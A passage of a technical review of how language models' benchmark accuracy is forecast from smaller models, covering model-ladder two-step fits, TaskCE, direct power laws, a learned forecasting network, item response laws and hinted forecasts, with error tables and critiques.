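At very high loss, the second formula gives an accuracy of 26%, close to guessing. The table applies both steps to the smallest ladder run, the largest ladder run and the 7-billion-parameter target:

| Model and training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Constant | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy |
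|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M, 3.8 billion | 0.475 | 0.502 | 0.450 | 1.427 | 27.5% |
| 1.3B, 256 billion | 0.306 | 0.183 | 0.450 | 0.939 | 39.0% |
| 7B, 3.95 trillion | 0.208 | 0.095 | 0.450 | 0.753 | 51.5% |

The target scored about 49%, and the paper's own forecast missed by 0.6 points. The forecast here is further off because the published constants are rounded. An exponent of 0.226, which also rounds to 0.23, would give 50.0%. In this part of the curve, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss shifts predicted accuracy by nearly 2 points, so step 1 has to be very precise.

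The formulas also imply that accuracy has a ceiling of about 77%, because a model of unlimited size with unlimited training text would still have a loss of 0.45. That ceiling is a long way from any of the data, so it deserves little weight in a forecast.

### How large the errors were

Bhagia and colleagues tried three intermediate losses: the benchmark loss, the general loss on C4, and a loss that also takes the wrong options into account. These are the errors in percentage points of accuracy, first for the 7B target and then for the 13B target:

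| Test | Benchmark loss | C4 loss | Loss with wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 2.6 | 9.0 / 10.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 4.7 | 5.9 / 8.7 |
| PIQA | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 1.2 | 2.5 / 2.4 |
| SocialIQA | 1.2 / 1.7 | 3.7 / 4.7 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 / 3.5 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 / 3.7 | 1.0 / 5.1 | 3.5 / 0.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 / 10.0 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 4.5 / 5.4 |
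| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 / 11.1 | 0.9 / 2.5 | 13.1 / 12.3 |
| Mean | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 | 5.1 / 5.3 |

Forecasts from the benchmark loss were within 2 points on the first four tests, except for one miss of 2.1 on HellaSwag. On the two ARC sets, they were about 8 to 11 points too low. The C4 loss has the lowest mean error, although it isn't measured on the tests. The researchers still recommend the benchmark loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions than the other six tests, and because loss on web pages may be a poor guide to tests on unusual subjects.

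The ARC-Challenge forecast seems to have gone wrong because the ladder models' losses flattened in a way that didn't continue in the larger target models. In the fitted curve, the loss due to size is 702,975/N^0.79, which falls from 0.20 for the smallest ladder models to 0.045 for the largest and 0.012 at 7 billion parameters, so a larger model could hardly do any better. But the 7B target had a lower loss than predicted, and the 13B target's loss was even further below its forecast.

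The form of the law may be part of the problem. *Skaling* (2026), by researchers at Meta, finds that laws of this kind systematically mispredict loss for models with very little or very much training text per parameter, because they treat the effects of size and data as independent. A version that lets the two interact reduced the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The 7B target has about 570 tokens per parameter, well above the ladder's maximum of 200.

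A final forecast can be accurate even when one or both steps are not. On BoolQ, which Bhagia and colleagues left out of the main comparison as too noisy, the predicted loss was off by 11.4%, and the accuracy predicted from the true loss was off by 4.3%. The complete forecast was off by only 1.8% because the two errors partly cancelled. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast for the 13B model was off by 18.5% but the accuracy forecast by only 4.7%, because the curve relating loss to accuracy is shallow there. Forecasters should report the error of each step as well as the total.

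Forecast accuracy depends heavily on the size of the ladder. With the full ladder, the relative error on MMLU was 1.3% for the 7B target. With a ladder that took 0.1% of the target's compute, it was about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced the error more than training the small ones for longer. The researchers also used the same 16 models to forecast the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter target, which took about 220 times the ladder's total compute. The errors grew overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA.

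Bhagia and colleagues also merged the two steps into a single formula that predicts accuracy directly from N and D. They report average errors of more than 30 points for it, but they also write that it did worse than the two-step forecast on only four of the eight tests. If both statements are true, its errors on those four must average more than 55 points. Errors that large mean the fit failed. The formula has seven constants to fit to 16 models, and it can't use intermediate checkpoints. Its failure is therefore not evidence against one-step forecasts in general. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 points for a different one-step law.

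### Taking the wrong answers into account

If distractors make accuracy hard to predict, a loss that includes them should help. Bhagia and colleagues tested this with a measure they call TaskCE. For each question, they turn the options' length-corrected scores into shares that add up to 1 and take the negative logarithm of the correct option's share, then average the results over all questions. TaskCE is the loss version of the correct-choice probability, but it uses length-corrected scores instead of the probabilities of whole answers.

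TaskCE did slightly better in step 2. When the researchers supplied the targets' true losses, the average relative error in accuracy was 2.75% with TaskCE and 3.6% with the benchmark loss. Schaeffer and colleagues had left open how much a forecast would improve with information about distractors. For whole benchmarks and this way of including the distractors, the improvement was small. It is also uncertain, because the researchers tested only two target models and used a different type of curve for each measure.

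The problem was in step 1, where the scaling law didn't fit TaskCE as well as it fit the benchmark loss. It overestimated the benefit of longer training for both the smallest and the largest ladder models, and the target models had trained for even longer relative to their size. The predicted TaskCE was off by 4% to 5% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, the complete forecast was off by 18% to 20% with TaskCE, compared with about 1% with the benchmark loss.

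TaskCE varies within a very narrow range, so an error of that size does more harm here than it would in a forecast based on benchmark loss. On PIQA, a two-option test about everyday physical tasks, guessing gives a TaskCE of 0.69, and a model with 83% accuracy has a TaskCE of 0.65. At 0.65, the correct option's average share is only 52%, because the length correction pushes the options' shares together. For the 13B model, a 0.6% error in the predicted TaskCE led to a 2.9% error in accuracy on PIQA, and a 4.7% error led to a 19.5% error in accuracy on ARC-Challenge.

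These results partly support the distractor explanation, because a measure that includes the distractors is a better guide to accuracy but harder to predict from small models. This agrees with the finding that correct-choice probability follows compute less closely than the probability of the correct answer. But TaskCE gave better forecasts than the benchmark loss on four tests and worse ones on the other four, including the two largest, so the results don't suggest that adding distractors to the loss will generally improve forecasts.

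The comparison is also a limited test of that idea. TaskCE averages over all questions before extrapolation, so the comparison doesn't test the proposal to fit a separate trend to each distractor. A version based on uncorrected probabilities might have a wider range and be less sensitive to small errors, but it would no longer match how the benchmark is scored.

### Why ignoring distractors can work

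A forecast can come within a point on MMLU without direct information about distractors, even though results on single questions are erratic. The ladder models' accuracy already reflects the distractors, so the curve in step 2 includes their typical effect at each level of loss. The forecast works if that typical effect changes in the same way from the ladder to the target.

Suppose that between two models, the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.10 on every question, while the loss on the strongest distractor falls by an average of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. The margin then grows by 0.04 on average, but it has a 34% chance of shrinking on any single question. If the variations are independent, the average over MMLU's 14,042 questions has a standard error of less than 0.001. A forecaster who knows only the loss on the correct answers can therefore forecast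 the benchmark despite often being wrong about individual questions, as long as the distractors' average loss keeps changing with that loss in the same way. The spread of the margins must also change regularly, because it affects accuracy.

Adding questions to a benchmark averages out only the variations that are independent across questions. ARC-Easy has more questions than PIQA or SocialIQA, yet its forecasts were far worse, in part because the average loss predicted in step 1 was wrong. A change of training text can also shift the probabilities of many distractors at once, but that did not happen here, because all the ladder models and both targets were trained on the same mixture.

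### Checkpoint noise as a warning sign

Noise in a ladder model's benchmark loss may help forecasters identify in advance which tests will be hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much this loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across ten tests, including BoolQ and WinoGrande, the variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of step 2 for the 7B target, and of 0.86 for the 13B target.

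The result depends heavily on WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest step 2 error, at 23.7%. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published figures for the 7B target is only about 0.33. The correlation is also low, about 0.32, when all ten tests are included but the error of the complete forecast replaces the step 2 error. Heineman and colleagues' similar finding across 30 tests is better evidence that noisy benchmarks are harder to forecast. The practical advice is still sensible, because checking the last checkpoints of a small model takes very little compute. HellaSwag and PIQA had the least noise, and the ladder predicted both well. However, CommonsenseQA was noisier than ARC-Challenge, and its forecast was much better.

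### Other training text

A two-step forecast assumes that the large model lies on the same curve from loss to accuracy as the small ones. Different training text can break this assumption, especially if the intermediate loss is a general one. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers of benchmarks such as MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and varied one aspect of training at a time. The two losses were related by

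benchmark loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given text can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training text moved this curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, made little difference, and model size and optimiser settings hardly mattered. So two models with the same loss on C4 can have quite different benchmark losses if one was trained on educational web pages and the other on a broader collection. This result justifies Gadre and colleagues' decision to limit their claim to models trained on the same data.

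Using the benchmark loss as the intermediate avoids this shift, since the forecaster measures it on the test itself. The curve from benchmark loss to accuracy may still shift, because training text also affects the probabilities of the distractors. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied only losses, so their results don't show how much this curve moves.

Some changes in the data matter less. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding a set of training data. Models of all sizes, trained with any of these strategies, fell on a single curve relating validation loss to mean accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The paper's conclusion that validation loss predicts capability "independent of training setting" seems too broad, because expanding a data set probably has less effect on what a model learns than replacing the text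 altogether, and an average over five tests can hide shifts in opposite directions.

Hu and colleagues tested a single curve under harder conditions. For each of 66 tasks, they fitted one sigmoid from general loss to accuracy, using models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters trained on 24 different texts. They then used the curve to predict the accuracy of new models from their true loss, so any error came from step 2. The mean error was 3.56 percentage points. For Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, whose sizes, training texts and architectures differed from those in the fit, the error was about four times as high as for new runs of familiar models.

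Since accuracy varied little among these small models, an error of 3 or 4 points is worse than it sounds. Hu and colleagues include a useful baseline that always predicts the average accuracy of the models in the fit:

| Test | Error with the sigmoid | Error when always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.6 points | 3.9 points |
| BoolQ | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |
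| HellaSwag | 4.0 points | 6.6 points |

On MMLU, knowing a model's exact loss on general text improved the forecast by only 0.3 points. In the plotted examples, the curve also predicted too high an accuracy for a model with 150 million parameters and too low an accuracy for one with 1 billion. These results are compatible with the ladder study, which fitted its curve to one training mixture and obtained its best MMLU forecasts from the benchmark loss. They show that a curve fitted to pooled data from many kinds of models is a poor substitute for a ladder built to match the target.

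### A curve with many losses

Developers who want to choose between mixtures of training text can't keep the text fixed. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, therefore replaced the single loss in the sigmoid with a weighted sum of losses on many different texts:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k₁L₁ + k₂L₂ + … + B))

Each L is the loss on one validation set, and each benchmark has its own weights. If a new mixture improves a model's mathematics and harms its general knowledge, the average loss might not change, but this formula can predict higher accuracy on one test and lower on another. The researchers needed more than 200 validation sets for an accurate fit.

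They report low errors on 14 benchmarks, but the test was easier than a backtest. They collected 100 checkpoints from models of several sizes, fitted the formula to 80 and checked it on the other 20. A test checkpoint may come from the same training run as one used in the fit, and the design doesn't require the formula to extrapolate to a larger model. With over 200 weights and only 80 checkpoints, many different sets of weights could fit the data equally well, and they might give different predictions for a model outside the fitted range.

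Li and colleagues combined the formula with a law that predicts losses from model size and mixture, fitted to models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used the resulting forecasts to choose a mixture for the last stage of training a larger model, which has 55 billion parameters but uses only 1.2 billion for any one token. The model's weighted average over seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 52.6% and 51.9% for mixtures chosen with two earlier laws and 49.6% for one designed by hand. This shows that the method can rank mixtures, though its lead over the best rival is small. The comparison doesn't measure how close the predicted accuracies were to the actual ones.

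### Small models that are still guessing

Step 2 needs some small models that score above chance, but step 1 does not. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge followed their formula closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Adding the point with zero loss and perfect accuracy fixes the far end of the curve, but it doesn't make step 2 possible in such a case, because accuracy could begin to rise at any loss between zero and the best small model's loss.

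The letter format creates this situation, and Bhagia and colleagues examined it separately. With letters, both of their target models scored at about chance at first, then improved rapidly, and then continued to improve slowly. Each model's rapid rise came at the same point on every test, which is what one would expect if the models were learning the format and not the subjects. That point was around step 70,000 for the 7B model (about 290 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP) and step 20,000 for the 13B model (about 170 billion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP).

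The two amounts of compute are very similar, and the largest ladder run used about a sixth as much. But other forecasters can't treat them as a threshold, because OLMo 2 1B used at least 2 × 10^22 FLOP and still scores barely above chance on MMLU with letters.

No sigmoid could fit all three phases, so the researchers fitted sigmoids only to checkpoints from the slow phase of the target models' own training. They needed a separate curve for each model because the 7B and 13B models had different letter accuracies at the same benchmark loss, even though they were trained on the same data mixture. The complete forecasts for MMLU were off by only 0.3 and 0.4 points. However, the fit used checkpoints up to about halfway through the 7B model's training and a quarter of the way through the 13B model's. A developer could therefore use this method only after starting a run, to decide whether to finish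 it.

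## Forecasting accuracy directly

A two-step forecast assumes that one average loss largely determines a model's accuracy on a test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that accuracy follows a simple curve in that loss on fewer than half of the tests they examined. Several other methods skip the average loss and predict accuracy from compute, the model's earlier accuracy, the difficulty of each question, or how small models perform when they get hints.

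### How often accuracy follows a simple curve

Lourie and colleagues re-examined the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained, using results on 46 tests. They checked whether accuracy on each test followed a straight line when plotted against an exponential transformation of the loss, as it had for averages. Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) fitted this relation closely. On the other 28, as the loss improved, accuracy fell, changed direction, rose very noisily, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

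That last group, which Lourie and colleagues call "breakthrough" scaling, follows an S-shaped curve. Meta and the model-ladder study used this kind of curve in their forecasts, so a test in this group isn't necessarily unpredictable. It is hard to forecast from models on the flat part of the curve and easier from models on the slope. Lourie and colleagues don't give a numerical cut-off for a close fit, and they didn't run a backtest. The 39% is best read as the share of tests in a broad collection that one particular curve fits, over one range of mostly small models. Gadre and colleagues had restricted their forecasts to 17 tests on which a small model was already well above chance.

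The experimental setup matters too. Ten of the tests also appear in DataDecide, whose models Magnusson and colleagues trained on some of the same texts. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4, so that both sets of models could share one axis, and three tests behaved differently:

| Test | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Upward trend | Upward trend with a different shape and amount of noise |
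| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Clean trend |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No trend |

The BoolQ result has a simple explanation: the DataDecide models cover too narrow a range of losses to reveal the trend. The other two are harder to explain because the setups differ in many ways, including model architecture, prompts, the number of solved examples and, for some tests, the answer format. CommonsenseQA also had fewer options in one setup, which raises the chance level. Changing from cloze scoring to letters can alter a curve's shape by itself, but this comparison can't show whether it did here. Lourie and colleagues excluded SocialIQA, another of the ten tests, because one version of the evaluation software had wrong answers in its key.

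The text used to measure the loss can change which training text looks better. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama lie on the same HellaSwag curve when loss is measured on C4, but the C4 models appear much better at equal loss when it is measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the order of the two training texts reverses. This is probably because C4 contains little code. A model trained on it has to be larger, or train for longer, to reach a given loss on code, and either also makes it better at ordinary English.

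### A power law for accuracy

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. For models trained with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, it proposes

−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing:

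Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Q is therefore 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect model. To estimate the chance score, Krajewski and colleagues train ten tiny models with less than 10^17 FLOP each and use their average score instead of 1/K. This accounts for tests where a model without relevant knowledge does slightly better or worse than random choice.

The formula can produce a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. In this invented example, a test has four options and A/C^α halves with every tenfold increase in compute (α ≈ 0.30):

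| Compute, relative to the smallest model | −ln Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 26% |
| 10 | 2 | 35% |
| 100 | 1 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 83% |

Two exact measurements would be enough to calculate the rest of the table, but real measurements near chance are far from exact. On the 1,172 questions of ARC's harder set, an accuracy of 26.4% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The calculated value of −ln Q is 3.3 if the score is one standard error too high and 6.6 if it is one standard error too low. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fit the law only to models that score at least 5 points above chance.

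They trained 130 models in all, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For the main backtest they used models with 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as that limit. They also tried a more flexible formula, the broken neural scaling law, which lets the trend bend once and has six constants instead of two. These are the average errors in percentage points:

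| Test | Power law | Curve with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| All twelve tests | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The power law performs worst on GSM8K, where models write out answers to maths problems. Among the multiple-choice tests, its largest error is on HellaSwag. Its error on LBPP, a programming test with low scores, is only 1.5 points, but that is 13% of the actual score. The more flexible curve did better on six of the twelve tests, which do not include MMLU. The power law's advantage therefore comes mainly from avoiding large errors.

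Krajewski and colleagues also compared the power law with two-step forecasts fitted below the same compute limit. The average error was 1.5 points for the power law and 4.7 points for a two-step forecast with an S-shaped curve. They describe these as averages over all benchmarks, but the power law's figure matches the average over only the first five tests in the table, all of them multiple-choice. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to mistakes in the predicted loss, which grow when the second step converts loss into accuracy.

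The direct forecast may also have done better because its power law has a floor and ceiling built in, since Q can only run from 0 to 1. The two-step forecast had to estimate both ends of its S-shaped curve from the data. The model-ladder study had avoided part of this problem by adding a point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. The paper comparing the two methods also mentions dropping runs near chance only for the power law. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that skipping the loss improved the forecasts.

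The choice of intermediate measure made little difference within this family of models. S-shaped curves based on the log-probability of the correct answer, general loss or the Brier score each explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. The curves can fit well even though results on single questions are erratic, because they use averages over whole tests and every model had the same training mixture.

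A second version of the law allows the number of tokens per parameter to vary:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula resembles the scaling law for loss, without the constant for unavoidable loss. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted it, they held out all runs above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and all runs at 160 tokens per parameter, their highest ratio. The average error on those held-out runs was 1.8 points. The one-step formula in the ladder study failed badly, but it had seven constants fitted to only 16 models.

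Both versions assume that unlimited compute would bring accuracy to 100%. Errors in a test's answer key make that impossible, and an appendix adds a lower ceiling for such cases. The assumption matters little while scores are around 50%, but much more for a model close to the ceiling.

### Different tests and different ranges

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues examined every test in a broad collection that included BIG-Bench tasks, and counted S-shaped trends as irregular. Krajewski and colleagues examined twelve popular tests, used a formula that can produce an S-shape, and excluded models that still scored close to chance. They acknowledge that their forecasts are reliable only above an amount of compute that differs from test to test, and that accuracy on collections like BIG-Bench may look step-like or change direction. Once accuracy on a familiar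 test has begun to rise, it may therefore be quite predictable over the next sevenfold increase in compute, even though most tests in a larger collection show no simple trend among small models.

Training text explains some but not all of the difference. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the 39% figure and Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that loss corresponds to capability when the training text is fixed. Fixing the text should prevent the reversals between C4 and RedPajama. But Lourie and colleagues report that most tests lacked a predictable trend even when the training text and the text used to measure loss both stayed the same.

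Krajewski and colleagues also trained a second set of models on different text, C4 alone, at 44 levels of compute. The law fitted eight tests on which these models scored more than 10 points above chance, but the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. The form of the law still applied to some tests after the change of text, but a forecaster could not have reused the earlier constants and would have had nothing to fit on the remaining tests.

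### A network that learns from other training runs

If accuracy curves come in many shapes, a forecaster could learn the shapes from examples instead of choosing a formula. Hu and colleagues, a group that includes Lourie and Cho, trained a neural network called NeuNeu to do this. It takes three kinds of input:

- the accuracies that a model has reached so far on a test
- the amount of training between those measurements, and between the last one and the date to be forecast
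- the probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 individual pieces of text

The last input replaces the average loss. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately good on all text and the other is excellent on easy text but poor on hard text. The network can use that difference.

The network's training examples came from 144 DataDecide runs on 24 text datasets, each evaluated on 66 tests. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic (S-shaped) curves that predict accuracy from average loss, even though the curves used the new model's true future loss.

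The 66 tests are less varied than the number suggests. They consist of MMLU's 57 subjects and nine other benchmarks, so the headline error is mostly an error on MMLU subjects:

| Test | S-shaped curve from loss | Network without text probabilities | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average subject | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
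| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing the curve with a network that reads past accuracies, as the middle column shows. Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the gain to this change and about 10% to the text probabilities. Adding the average loss to the accuracy history didn't help. This supports their view that averaging throws away useful information, but the amount recovered on most tests is a few tenths of a point.

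Unlike the network, the S-shaped curve also didn't take the new run's past accuracies as input. If a model is 4 points above the usual curve after 20% of its training, the network can use that gap to predict that it will stay somewhat above. Past accuracies alone don't ensure better forecasts, because an existing network trained on artificial learning curves also received them and did only about as well as the S-shaped curve. But the main comparison has no baseline that simply carries the last observed accuracy forward, so it is hard to judge how much forecasting skill an error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag reflects.

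Hu and colleagues tested the network on new random seeds, on C4, which they had excluded from its training, and on Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B. It had the lowest error in every setting, and its lead was largest on the unfamiliar model families. They also withheld 13 randomly chosen tests, and the error on these didn't rise. On average, about 11 of the 13 would be MMLU subjects, so this mostly shows that the network can forecast one MMLU subject after learning from others.

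The network also gives a range for its forecast, unlike a single fitted curve. The range meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 77.6%. When two runs were compared on the same test, the network correctly predicted which would end up doing better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

Such a network needs data from the first fifth of the large model's own training, so a developer can use it to decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. The other methods try to forecast a large model's accuracy from smaller models, which is harder.

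### A difficulty for every question

The item response law of Truong and colleagues gives every question its own S-shaped curve, S. In its simplest form, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty z is

S(θ − z)

A model with θ = 0 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty +1. If θ rises to 1, the chances become 88% and 50%.

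Truong and colleagues estimated the questions' difficulties from models trained on five of DataDecide's 25 training datasets. For each of the other 20 datasets, they estimated the abilities of smaller models, extended the trend in ability to 1 billion parameters, and averaged the resulting predictions over all the questions.

Knowing the questions' difficulties in advance reduces the number needed to evaluate a model. If a model gets most medium questions right, very easy ones add little information, so the procedure picks harder ones next. Truong and colleagues used 50 questions per benchmark. They call this a 99.9% reduction, which would be right for 50 questions out of a total of 37,682. But 50 questions on each of ten benchmarks is 500, a 98.7% reduction.

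The questions were scored by the length-corrected probability of the correct answer as well as by right-or-wrong marks. Probabilities carry much more information per answer. In a simulation, estimating difficulty accurately took responses from only two models with probabilities, but at least 64 with right-or-wrong marks. The simulated data came from the same formula that was then fitted to them, so real questions are likely to need more models.

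The method improves forecasting less than its name suggests. Truong and colleagues measured how often the method ranked two training texts correctly, not how far its predicted accuracies were from the true ones. It beat the conventional fits on only four of the ten benchmarks. Its best version predicts a probability that ignores the distractors, so it would need a further step to forecast accuracy.

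The method can also use abilities estimated on one set of questions to predict accuracy on another. Truong and colleagues estimated models' abilities on ARC's easy set and combined them with the known difficulties of the harder questions to reproduce the trend on the harder set. Abilities on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. Part of this correlation must come from the wide range of models, since almost any two scores that improve with compute will be closely correlated across models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The transfer also requires other models' answers to the harder questions, so a developer can't use it to forecast results on a test that nobody has run on any model.

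### Hints that raise small models' scores

None of these methods gets far when every small model is at the floor. van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier until small models begin to succeed, and then work out how well a larger model would do without the help. They use three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
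- Logit mixing adds a stronger model's scores for each next token to those of the model being tested.

The hint level H is 0 for the original test and rises as the help increases. Accuracy then follows

accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) × S(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃))

F is a floor, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and the three β values are fitted constants. The curve's input is the sum of a compute term and a hint term, so a given amount of hints has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

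In the following invented example, F and L are 0, U is 1, and the expression inside the curve is 2 × (log₁₀ C − 24) + 10 × H:

| Compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10^20 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10^23 | 12% | (not needed) | (not needed) |

The two small models look the same when tested without hints, but their scores with hints show how much a hint and a tenfold increase in compute each improve performance. Those two effects are enough to calculate that the large model will score 12% without hints.

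The most detailed test used Delphi, a family of base models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest scores 25.9% on GSM8K, while all models below 10^22 FLOP score between 0.5% and 2%. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied logit mixing to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, even though it used a thousand times as much compute. Across five model families and three tests (GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions), the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points with a standard curve.

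In the paper, the standard curve predicted GSM8K accuracy 13 points too low when it was fitted to models with up to 10^20 FLOP. It predicted too high when it was fitted to only the three smallest models, which used at least 5,600 times less compute than the largest. The abstract reports the first error and the caption of the opening figure reports the second, so the two statements don't conflict. Scores that are all near zero hardly constrain an S-shaped curve, so slight noise can make the forecast too high or too low. In the worst case, a curve fitted to two Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%.

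A smoother metric didn't solve this problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a two-step forecast on the Delphi models, predicting the loss on GSM8K's written solutions and then predicting accuracy from that loss. When they fitted both steps to small models, the forecast was almost zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the second step was fitted only to scores near zero. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the predicted accuracy.

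Hinted forecasts also have weaknesses. On the Delphi models, masking and truncation had substantial errors in opposite directions when extrapolating beyond a factor of ten, so their average was good partly because the errors cancelled. Logit mixing's average error over nine choices of fitted models was 3.3 points when most of the models were trained three times with different random seeds, but 10.2 points with one seed each. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem or a stronger model that uses the same tokeniser.

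### Hints on a multiple-choice test

All three tests require written answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions and 14 other questions whose wording offered a set of possible answers. Their results therefore provide no direct evidence about forecasts for multiple-choice tests.

The formula could be adapted by setting its lower limit to 1/K. Measurement is the harder problem, because a small gain over guessing is much harder to detect than a small gain over zero. Small models would need stronger hints, or the test would need more questions, before their scores could show a trend.

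The hints would also have to be of the right kind. Striking out two of the three distractors at random lifts every guesser from 25% to 50% and reveals nothing about which model is closer to knowing the answer. van Adrichem and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a model's score with hints depends only on its score without them, the hinted scores can't improve the forecast. They illustrate it with a procedure that supplies the correct answer at random on a share H of the problems:

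hinted accuracy = H + (1 − H) × original accuracy

Every model that scores zero without hints has the same hinted curve. A useful hint for a multiple-choice question would have to help some models more than others, as the first half of an explanation might.

In the letter format, a model that can't connect options with letters would stay near 25% even if such hints nearly revealed the answer. A rise in the hinted scores might then show when models learn to use the letters, but it would be of little help in predicting how many questions they will eventually answer correctly. Cloze scoring would avoid this problem, and it would be fairly easy to try by placing part of an explanation before "Answer:" and scoring the options as usual.

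### How far each forecast reached

The methods' errors are not directly comparable, because some of the forecasts were much harder than others:

| Method | What was held out | Distance | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | Larger models with the same training mixture | Up to 6.7 times the compute limit of the fit | Cloze on multiple-choice tests; written answers on others | Average error of 2.0 points |
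| Learned network | The last 80% of new runs | Up to 5 times the compute already spent on the run | Cloze | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Item response law | Models trained on 20 other texts | Various distances, up to 1 billion parameters | Cloze | Better rankings on four of ten tests |
| Hinted law, Delphi models | The largest model | 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted model | Written answers | Error of under 3 points on GSM8K |

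The model ladder's two-step forecasts had average errors of about 4 points, larger than those of the direct power law. But their target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder. On ARC-Challenge, the ladder's error was more than 10 points and the power law's was 0.7, but nobody knows how accurate the power law would have been if extrapolated as far as the ladder. A fair test would fit both methods to the same small models and compare their forecasts for targets at several multiples of those models' compute. Krajewski and colleagues made this comparison only within their own, much shorter range of extrapolation.

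Of the direct forecasts, the hinted law extrapolated furthest, but its thousandfold result is for one model on one test. The first step of Meta's forecast for Llama 3 405B extrapolated even further, but that forecast was also a single result.

None of the four methods was tested on models that were just beginning to answer with letters. The direct power law leaves out models within 5 points of chance, so it would have had no data from before that point. The learned network might do better in a long training run. Letter accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose sharply after about 7% of its training, so a forecaster who waited for the first 20% would already have seen the rise. The forecaster would still have to retrain the network on letter scores, because it was trained only on cloze curves.
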